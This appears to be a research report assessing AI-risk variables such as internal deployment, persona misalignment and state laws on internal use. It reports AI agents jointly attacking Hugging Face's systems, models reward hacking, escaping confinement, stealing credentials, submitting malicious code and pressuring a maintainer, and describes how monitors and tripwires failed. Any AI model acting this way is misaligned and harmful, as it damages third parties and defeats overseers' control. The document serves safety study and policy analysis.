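Bostrom's discussion of containment is closer to what went wrong. He considered keeping an AI in a "box" cut off from the outside world and adding tripwires, which are tests that shut the system down at the first sign of dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's box did not fully isolate its agents, and the company had left its best tripwire switched off. So the older literature did foresee this kind of failure, but as a problem of containment. Sotala's table also treated it that way, listing confined AI under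 ways of achieving autonomy.

### Pulling internal use and visibility apart

Two hypothetical companies have identical models, equally close rivals and the same rate of progress. Both publish every serious failure and let independent inspectors read all their records. The first sells its model to hospitals and doesn't use it in-house. The second doesn't release its model but runs it on the computers that will train the next one. Outsiders can learn as much about one company as the other, but only the second deploys its model internally.

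Two companies could both keep their models in-house, for the same work and with the same safeguards, but differ in visibility because one admits inspectors and the other publishes nothing. Use outside the company can also be well hidden, as when a company secretly sells a model to one intelligence agency.

The best argument for the redescription claim is that the two variables tend to occur together in practice. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes internally deployed systems as the ones AI researchers have the least visibility into. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that governments and the public generally can't see internal deployment, because most legal duties begin when a company releases a system.

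The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a test OpenAI created after the incident to measure how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production. This change doesn't let outsiders see more, so risk can vary a great deal while visibility stays the same. The test is better evidence than the overall gap between internal and public use in the earlier worked example, because OpenAI changed the configuration deliberately.

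But both versions of the test were internal. The set-up made the difference, and a company can use its production set-up in-house or leave it out for an outside customer. The result supports differential configuration as a variable but doesn't show that the place of deployment adds anything. OpenAI also reports that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The company improved those monitors using lessons from the incident, so they might do less well on a new kind of failure.

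### Which variables pointed to July

The 2021 framework's longer list included how similar AI systems are to each other ("homogeneity") and whether they cooperate or fight ("interactions between AI systems"). The table describes the two incidents using these two variables and the four older ones.

| Variable | Attack on Hugging Face | Breach of OpenAI's research computers |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | One incident can't establish it | One incident can't establish it |
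| Competitive pressure | High in the industry, but its role is uncertain | The same |
| Visibility | Low until the victim disclosed the attack | Low until OpenAI disclosed the breach |
| Origin of misalignment | Probably training that rewarded cheating | Less clear, since a different model was also active |
| Interactions between AI systems | Cooperation among about 700 agents | Agents built on the work of others |
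| Homogeneity | High: about 95% were copies of one model | Probably lower |

Newport blamed the July attack on racing. OpenAI said it switched off safeguards to measure what its models could do, and a company with no rivals would want to know that too. Competition may have made OpenAI less careful or quicker to restart the tests, but neither OpenAI nor METR gives evidence on this.

The origin of misalignment did help predict the cheating. The cheating looks like outer misalignment, and developers have known for years that AI systems find ways to cheat on tests. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that training had then reinforced it. Someone who had followed this in June could have predicted that agents given impossible tasks would look for a way round them, but would have had less reason to expect hundreds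 of agents to do it together.

Homogeneity and interactions do better on that point. Copies of one model are likely to react in the same way to the same opportunity, and nearly all the agents present joined the attack. METR noted that they immediately understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because they were similar models doing similar tasks. Training may also have contributed, since OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging began when agents generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together. These two variables from the framework come closer than any newer one to predicting the most surprising feature of the incident, although nobody could have used them to predict the involvement of Hugging Face or the July date.

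The internal deployment variable would have directed attention to the right place. In June 2026, an analyst using only the four older variables would have described OpenAI's public products and its internal tests in almost the same way, apart from their visibility. An analyst who also asked about internal use might have found that the tests ran without the usual monitors and gave agents a shared service. But Apollo Research's two main dangers were AI that does AI research and the secret accumulation of power, and neither is what happened. The older lists were a better guide to how the agents would behave, and the newer variable was a better guide to where the safeguards were weak.

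No list included the difficulty of the test, which may have mattered as much as anything in the table. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader argued that impossible tasks are a standard way to produce cheating, and that the large share of such tasks in ExploitGym was a significant cause of the attack. Another reader thought people had long ago predicted the broad pattern, in which capable AI pursues an unremarkable goal with little regard for what humans want, but had not predicted details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their own runs.

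### What one incident can't establish

It's easy to choose variables that fit an incident after reading about it. A fair test would require analysts to make their predictions beforehand, and to be right about the internal tests that went well too. Nobody has published how many internal tests of comparable models ended without trouble, so there is no failure rate to compare with the rate for public products.

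Even a long list of internal incidents could mislead readers about whether internal deployment adds risk. Suppose that developers run 900 of 1,000 risky tests in-house, outside evaluators run the other 100, and 1% of each group goes wrong. Nine of the ten failures will then be internal, although running a test in-house adds no risk. Real failures may also be concentrated inside AI companies because most runs of powerful models with the safeguards off happen there.

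The Hugging Face attack is also unusually well known because the victim had good security staff. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens of other incidents that METR had documented across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation. Otherwise, which cases become known depends on who was affected and what companies chose to disclose.

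METR's investigation of the July attack did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had no access to the model behind 95% of the activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Some readers on LessWrong thought these terms too restrictive for an independent inquiry. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. One noted gap is how OpenAI used the main model, which an outsider would need to know to judge whether the model was internally deployed.

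### Internal deployment on the three tests

Internal deployment passes the description test because two companies can match on all four older variables while only one uses its AI in-house. In practice it is closely linked to visibility, since outsiders often can't tell how a company uses a model unless the company lets them see.

The components of internal deployment do better on the prediction test than the combined variable. Judging by OpenAI's follow-up test, safeguards pass, at least for predicting this kind of misbehaviour, but nobody has shown how much they change the chance of a takeover. Privileged access plausibly passes, because an agent already inside a laboratory faces fewer barriers to the research computers, but the July incidents provide no comparison group. The use of AI for AI research also passes, for the reasons in the previous section, but it is the same as R&D automation,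 so a forecaster who lists both would count it twice. Nobody has shown that knowing a system is "internal" improves a forecast that already accounts for these components.

Internal deployment passes the intervention test more clearly. Concern about visibility leads to inspections and public reports, whereas OpenAI's main remedies would work even if nobody outside the company heard of them. The company now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and tests where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Someone could have drawn similar rules from Bostrom's tripwires in 2014, so the idea is new only in comparison with the four older variables. The British test went wrong outside any developer, so the same rules would be worth applying wherever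 someone runs a powerful model with its safeguards off.

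## Misaligned personas: experiments on narrow training

OpenAI's agents probably cheated in July because training had rewarded cheating, an explanation already familiar in 2021. Persona misalignment traces bad behaviour to an earlier source. A model's training text includes villains, liars and rogue machines, and later training can bring out one of these characters. The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which researchers train a model to do one narrow task badly and then find that it misbehaves in ways the training never covered.

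### How a model learns characters

Much of the text used in pretraining is by or about people, so predicting it well requires some representation of what they want and know. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. A model can't continue the story plausibly without representing David's wish for the job and Linda's ignorance of it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call the characters that a model can simulate "personas".

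After pretraining, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing replies that are helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues think this mostly selects and refines one character from those the model can already simulate. The other characters don't disappear. In one test, researchers wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned a secret goal without naming it. The model supplied the goal of making paperclips, the standard example in stories about AI takeover. It's hard to see how Claude's later training could have rewarded that goal, so it probably came from the stories.

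To predict what a training example will do, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version of this view, training works like updating a probability on new evidence:

P(character | request, answer) ∝ P(answer | request, character) × P(character)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each example raises the probability of the characters most likely to have given that answer.

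Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts by giving a 99% probability to a conscientious Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. Given an ordinary coding request, the conscientious Assistant leaves a security hole 2% of the time and the malicious one 60% of the time. One insecure answer then raises the malicious Assistant's probability from 1% to about 23%, and a second raises it to 90%. But if the user asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it equally often, and the probability would stay at 1% no matter how many examples followed.

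Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it clearly predicts that the same bad code should have different effects depending on whether anyone asked for it.

### Insecure code, with and without a request

Betley and colleagues had already made that comparison in 2025, in the experiment that introduced the term "emergent misalignment" and later appeared in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

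How often the models gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original team had picked because they produced interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance, which is the fairer estimate of how far the misalignment spread.

The experiment had two main controls. One used secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class on security. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The second matters most here because the model was trained on exactly the same code as in the main experiment. Betley and colleagues suggested that supplying insecure code implies bad intentions only when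 the user hasn't asked for it.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it inconsistent in other models. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did so in one. The two consistent cases each had more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In one test, models had to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

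Narrow training on bad advice can also produce misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% for medicine, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports. These figures come from a different set of questions than those used for bad code, so they don't show that bad advice is several times worse.

The rates are far below what the simple calculation above predicts, which is near-certain malice after 6,000 examples. Perhaps the model also learns narrower personas, such as an Assistant that behaves badly only when working with code.

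The timing also counts somewhat against the simple account. If the model learned to write bad code by becoming a bad character, the skill and the misalignment should appear together. But in one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, with no measurable misalignment. In five of the seven cases where misalignment did appear, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore call the misalignment an avoidable result of training for too long. Alternatively, the character may change early, but at first too slightly to be detected by asking the model questions.

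### What changed inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the change directly by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad code or bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features, many of which correspond to something people can recognise. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then artificially turned each one up to see whether the model misbehaved.

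Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, activates in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up in normal GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil villain. Turning it down in the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features activate on sarcasm.

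The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% for misalignment. This supports the idea that the model's character changes before its answers do, and weakens the objection from timing.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspect that training drew on something the model already contained.

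Anthropic researchers developed a similar method in 2025, called persona vectors. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a trait's vector v is the difference between two averages:

v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

Adding a positive multiple of v to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and adding a negative multiple suppresses it. Marks and colleagues report that this worked for evil, sycophancy and making things up. The model's activity shifted along the same vectors whether a trait came from instructions, examples in the conversation or training, which suggests that fine-tuning a model and asking it to play a part have something in common.

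Several results make it less likely that "persona" is only a label researchers attach to a model after it goes wrong. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) isolated the relevant internal directions before any harmful fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

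*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about the source. They found features in four open models that could push misalignment as high as 62%, then searched a million web pages from a pretraining collection for text that activated those features. The search repeatedly returned stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

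Two reasons for doubt remain. First, *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that a model encodes the same trait differently depending on which character is active, so a monitor built from the ordinary Assistant may work worst when a different character has taken over. Second, training on harmful data may damage a model's ability to keep characters apart, rather than select a bad one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while keeping its imitations of other characters unchanged. If the Assistant still turned bad, selection would be the better explanation.

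### The case that a persona is an old kind of mistake

The older literature had two main categories for how training goes wrong, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, and Kenton and colleagues (2022) sorted threat models partly by which of these they relied on. Specification gaming, roughly outer misalignment, occurs when training feedback rewards the wrong thing. Goal misgeneralisation, roughly inner misalignment, occurs when the feedback is fine but the system learns a different goal that happens to earn the same reward. The standard example is a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was.

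Emergent misalignment fits this scheme well. Rewarding insecure code is a faulty specification. Praising Nazis is misgeneralisation, because nothing in the data rewarded it. The coin agent learned "go right" because that worked as well as "get the coin" in its training levels. Likewise, "write insecure code" and "be malicious" both fit the 6,000 insecure answers. The only thing special about a language model is that its pretraining makes "be malicious" easy to learn, and every learning system learns some things more easily than others.

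The two categories also leave little room for a third, because training either rewarded a given piece of bad behaviour or it didn't. This is a strength, but also a weakness, because a category that covers everything training didn't reward is little help in predicting what a model will do.

Personas do allow more specific predictions, because a character bundles traits together. If a model behaves like a villain from fiction, it might also lie, threaten people and want power, even though training covered none of these, whereas we can't predict whether an agent would lie from the fact that it runs right instead of collecting coins. But "misaligned persona" covers several characters with different bundles of traits. Wang and colleagues found that turning up the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while turning up a sarcasm feature did produce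 more factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were also more likely to mention wanting control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

Personas also change with context. Dubiński and colleagues took models that looked safe on the standard questions and added cues from the training data to their prompts. In one experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes containing poison, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In other experiments, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as Python text, or a note that the request was for a class.

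| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Python format | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Python format | At most 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 examples of good behaviour | Python format | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | Mention of a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

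In the last row, asking for the insecure code didn't completely remove the misalignment from GPT-4.1, which qualifies the most important control in the original experiment. GPT-4o trained on the same data stayed at 0.3% even with the cue. The third row partly supports OpenAI's finding that retraining is easy. Wang and colleagues needed only 120 examples of secure code to bring misalignment down to 0.1%, but they didn't use such cues in that test.

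If a model changes character with the topic, it may have no single goal that "inner misalignment" could refer to. Marks and colleagues describe an extreme case. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could simulate someone who knows and lies, or it could switch, for those questions only, to simulating someone whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the system as a whole would be deceptive even though none of its characters was lying.

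The bundling of traits and the origin in human writing are better grounds for treating persona misalignment as distinctive than its variation with context, which some older variables share. An agent could misgeneralise in one setting and not in another, and researchers who study reward-seeking also treat it as varying between kinds of task.

### Permission to cheat

The best study for the intervention test is one that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025, because it concerns the kind of training that companies use.

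Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about reward hacking, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where hacking earned reward. The model learned to hack and became misaligned in other ways. Someone thinking in terms of outer misalignment would fix the tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues also left the reward unchanged and told the model during training that hacking was allowed. This method, called inoculation prompting, substantially reduced the spread to other bad behaviour, although hacking still earned as much reward.

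Schreiber and Goldstein report that Tan and colleagues cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3% by adding such a prompt to the fine-tuning data. Marks and colleagues compare this method to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child acting rather than bullying.

Inoculation can also leave a bad persona that certain prompts still trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on facts that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time when given a formatting instruction from its training. They then trained it with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In most runs, this almost eliminated the behaviour when the prompt was absent. But restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often triggered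 the Hitler persona.

The researchers found smaller problems when the model trained on answers it had written itself, which is closer to how companies use reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then asked it unrelated questions with the inoculation prompt in place. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. With a harmless, similarly worded prompt, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment.

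The success of inoculation doesn't prove the persona account either, because it can be explained without a misaligned persona. If a model is learning to chase reward against its developers' wishes, giving it permission removes the conflict, since the instructions now allow what earns the reward.

Changing a model's training text is a more distinctive remedy. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. In a related result, Hu, Wright and colleagues report in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing Claude's tendency to hack, without containing any examples, could raise or lower the amount of hacking. The distinction between outer and inner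 alignment would not have led a developer to add descriptions of well-behaved AI to the training text.

### A rival origin in the pursuit of reward

A model might misbehave because it has learned to do whatever it expects to earn a high score, without having taken on a bad character. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and introduces a way to measure it. This is difficult because a model that seeks a high score and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader, the program that assigns the score, rewards the intended behavior.

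They solved this by changing what the model believes about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at the expense of honesty and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. If the copy that believes the grader prefers honesty then behaves more honestly than the other, the model is following the grader.

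They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Each version had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 16 points |
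| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more honest than the early one when honesty appeared to be rewarded. Anyone who tested it only under those conditions would have thought training had improved its character. Højmark and colleagues found the same upward trend, on average, for trivial coding-style choices where neither option was better. In a separate experiment, they trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests, which raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

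These results come from coding tasks and unreleased versions of an OpenAI model, but they show that reinforcement learning can produce serious dishonesty in a model whose behaviour depends on the expected score rather than on a generally bad character.

Theory gives some reason to expect more of this. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that training on a greater variety of tasks, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work on all of them, including seeking reward. If 1,000 attempts are divided evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has about 100 chances to be reinforced, while thinking about the grader could be reinforced in all 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly found that with enough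 variety, reward-seeking becomes dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

Personas could become less important over time. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that imitating people gives models roughly human goals, while training them to get correct answers may pull them away from those goals. Marks and colleagues accept that much larger amounts of later training could weaken their account, though they had seen no sign of this in 2025.

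A model trained by Anthropic shows how different the two kinds of misalignment can look. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own environments that they knew could be hacked. In simulated security tests, the model, "Hacker-Opus", broke out of its confinement, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key, even after describing the targets as real. The same model before this training never made an unauthorised attack. But where there was no obvious grader, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation. It is much more like the OpenAI agents, whose apparent motive was to pass their test, than like a model with a villainous persona.

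*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to reward hack through reinforcement learning alone and didn't become broadly misaligned. The model in the November 2025 study had first learned about hacking from documents or instructions, which may have led it to associate hacking with a particular kind of character. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference, but a forecaster who records only "the training rewarded cheating" would expect the same result from both models.

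### When a model's judgement and conduct differ

Most of the evidence for misaligned personas consists of models' answers to questions, but a model's answers can differ from its behavior. In July 2026, during one of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reran the scenario with variations and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful.

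If the Assistant's character governs what a model does, an Assistant that considers an attack harmful should be less likely to carry one out. The result is still consistent with the persona account if a different character is active during a hacking test, as in the experiments with cues. It is also consistent with reward-seeking, since knowing that something is harmful needn't matter to a model that is after a score. The replays don't show which account is right, but they do show that asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to predict its conduct.

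Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often said they were being tested. Their character may have improved, or they may have recognised the test. The late version of o3 also behaved best when it believed honesty would benefit it.

### Persona misalignment on the three tests

Persona misalignment fails the description test as a separate variable. It is one possible origin of misalignment, in which later training brings out a bad character from the pretraining text, so a scenario that fully describes the origin already settles whether a persona is involved. But writers usually describe the origin only as "outer" or "inner", and neither word distinguishes a model that acts like a villain from one that pursues a high score. The older variable, origin of misalignment, therefore needs a new value for personas.

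So the concept of persona misalignment can't add anything for a forecaster who already has a full account of the misalignment's origin. It can help a forecaster who knows only that the misalignment is "outer" or "inner" to predict how a model will behave. That forecaster would have no particular reason to expect that training on bad code leads to threats, that asking for the code mostly prevents this, or that mentioning a fishing trip brings it back. There is much less evidence about takeover itself, because researchers have mostly seen villainous characters talk about power, not carry out long plans to get it. Such a character might seek power where no grader is watching, while Hacker-Opus apparently wouldn't. That difference could matter a great deal in a gradual takeover, but in a sudden one it may matter little, as the 2021 researchers suspected was true of the difference between inner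 and outer misalignment.

The new value does best on the intervention test, because developers can change the instructions that accompany a reward, or the stories about AI in the pretraining text, without changing the reward. Inoculation may work for reasons unrelated to characters, so the experiments on pretraining text are the stronger evidence. The persona research also suggests repeating safety tests with the topics, wording and formats of the training data, an easy check that a search for one fixed wrong goal would probably leave out.

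## Policy value: laws that name internal use

Research on personas has mostly given developers new things to try in training, while internal deployment has become more of a policy subject. Three American states now mention the "internal use" of AI models in their laws, and the European Union's rules may cover it too. These laws provide a practical way to apply the intervention test. If legislators who knew only the older variables would have written the same clauses, the newer variable contributed nothing to them.

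### What companies have to do

The California Legislature acted first, with *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. The law applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its main duties on internal use fall on large developers of these models, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

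A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which could happen if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The framework must explain how the company manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

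New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has almost identical clauses. So does Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign it write a framework that takes into account the models they are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using".

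| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25, as a presumption |
| Regular report on internal use | Summary of risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | Summary to the state emergency management agency, on similar terms to New York | No separate report; signatories give the AI Office their framework within five business days of confirming it |
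| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, framework and audits in January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and their reporting forms include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. But the deadlines apply only to "critical safety incidents", a narrow category. It covers death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI would probably have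 had to report it under these rules only if the agents' conduct counted as that kind of deception.

### How the phrase reached the statutes

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentioned internal use before Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025. Recital 97 of the Act exempts some models that a company uses for "purely internal processes", but not models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the rules.

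In California, a senator amended SB 53 in July 2025, a month after an expert working group published its final report on frontier AI. That report strongly emphasised transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The law's findings cite the working group, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the law adopts key elements of the report. None of these documents links the internal-use clauses to a particular recommendation or researcher. Apollo Research later wrote that growing research and policy interest had led to California's clause, but it did not claim that its own work was responsible.

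An outline of the August 2025 version by Stanford Law School (2025) lists a clause headed "Internal use assessment publication". Under the law that passed a month later, companies send summaries to the state confidentially, and the public has no right to see them under the state's public records law. If the heading described the clause accurately, legislators kept the concern with internal use but gave up most of the public visibility, which suggests that the two are separate variables.

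The other two states mostly copied California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments replaced much of the text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the Illinois law closely tracks the other two. The phrase's adoption in three states is therefore weaker evidence of its value than if each legislature had arrived at it separately.

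### Whether "deploy" would have been enough

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. This supports the claim that the newer variables are older ones renamed, because the existing word "deploy" might have been enough to cover internal use.

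However, the review found that the texts could cover internal use only under specific interpretations, which a company's lawyers could dispute. In California, lawyers wouldn't need to dispute an interpretation, because the California Legislature defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. It therefore needed another term for internal use.

The legislature could have defined "deploy" more broadly to include internal use, but companies would then have had to publish a report on each new internal model. The law requires this report before or when a company deploys a new model, and it covers matters such as the languages the model supports and any restrictions on its use. Much of this makes little sense for a model that only employees can use, and companies would have resisted publishing details of unreleased products. With two terms, the legislature could require a public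 report at release and a confidential one about internal use.

The two terms still don't cover everything. Giving a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation isn't deployment under California's definition, and it isn't obviously internal use either. Neither term may cover a test like the one that went wrong at the UK AI Security Institute.

### What the older variables would have produced

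A legislator who knew only the four older variables could have written most of SB 53. Concern about visibility leads to published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and also to New York's register of developers and Illinois's audits. Concern about takeoff speed might lead to short deadlines and frequent reviews of the law. Competitive pressure is a reason to put the same duties on every large company, so that a careful one doesn't fall behind. Knowing about the origin of misalignment would have helped little, since none of these laws specifies how a company must train its models.

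Two of the clauses on internal use fit this list less easily. One covers how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, and the other covers how it manages the risk that the model gets around oversight. Both could make a company safer even if nobody outside learned about them.

The quarterly summaries are harder to credit to the newer variable. Someone who cares about visibility in general could argue for a law requiring companies to report every assessment of catastrophic risk, whether or not they have released the model. That law would produce the same summaries without mentioning internal use, and it would also cover training, testing and storage.

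This is a good reply, but a reporting duty has to start at some point. Product law normally uses the moment when something goes on sale. An in-house model may never go on sale, and a legislator who noticed this would be thinking about internal deployment, even if they called it something else.

The European Code provides some evidence on what happens without a separate clause. Samwald and colleagues ask for risk assessment throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at points the company can define by time, training compute, stage of development or the model's access to tools. This general wording covers models in internal use. But as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out, the detailed report on each model is due only when a company places that model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, regulators mainly receive the framework, a high-level description of the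 company's procedures.

So the strongest European duty again depended on release. That may be because the AI Act is a product law, which limited what the Code could demand, rather than because the drafters overlooked internal use. The Code does list the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. In these texts, "internal use" mainly adds a point at which duties begin, and the purpose of those duties was already familiar.

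### What the clauses leave uncovered

No state defines "extensively". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that the word could refer to how long a company uses a model, how many people rely on it or how many systems it connects to. A model can also move gradually from experiment to everyday use, with no single decision to deploy it. If a company adjusts the model daily and judges each change too small to matter, the model's abilities can change a lot before the next summary.

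Regulators in California and New York receive the company's summary without the data behind it, and neither state's law gives them an independent way to check it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois law, which is newer than both criticisms, partly addresses them. From 2028, an independent auditor with access to unredacted documents must check each year whether a large developer is complying. The audit covers the duties on internal use, but an auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework without showing that the framework was good.

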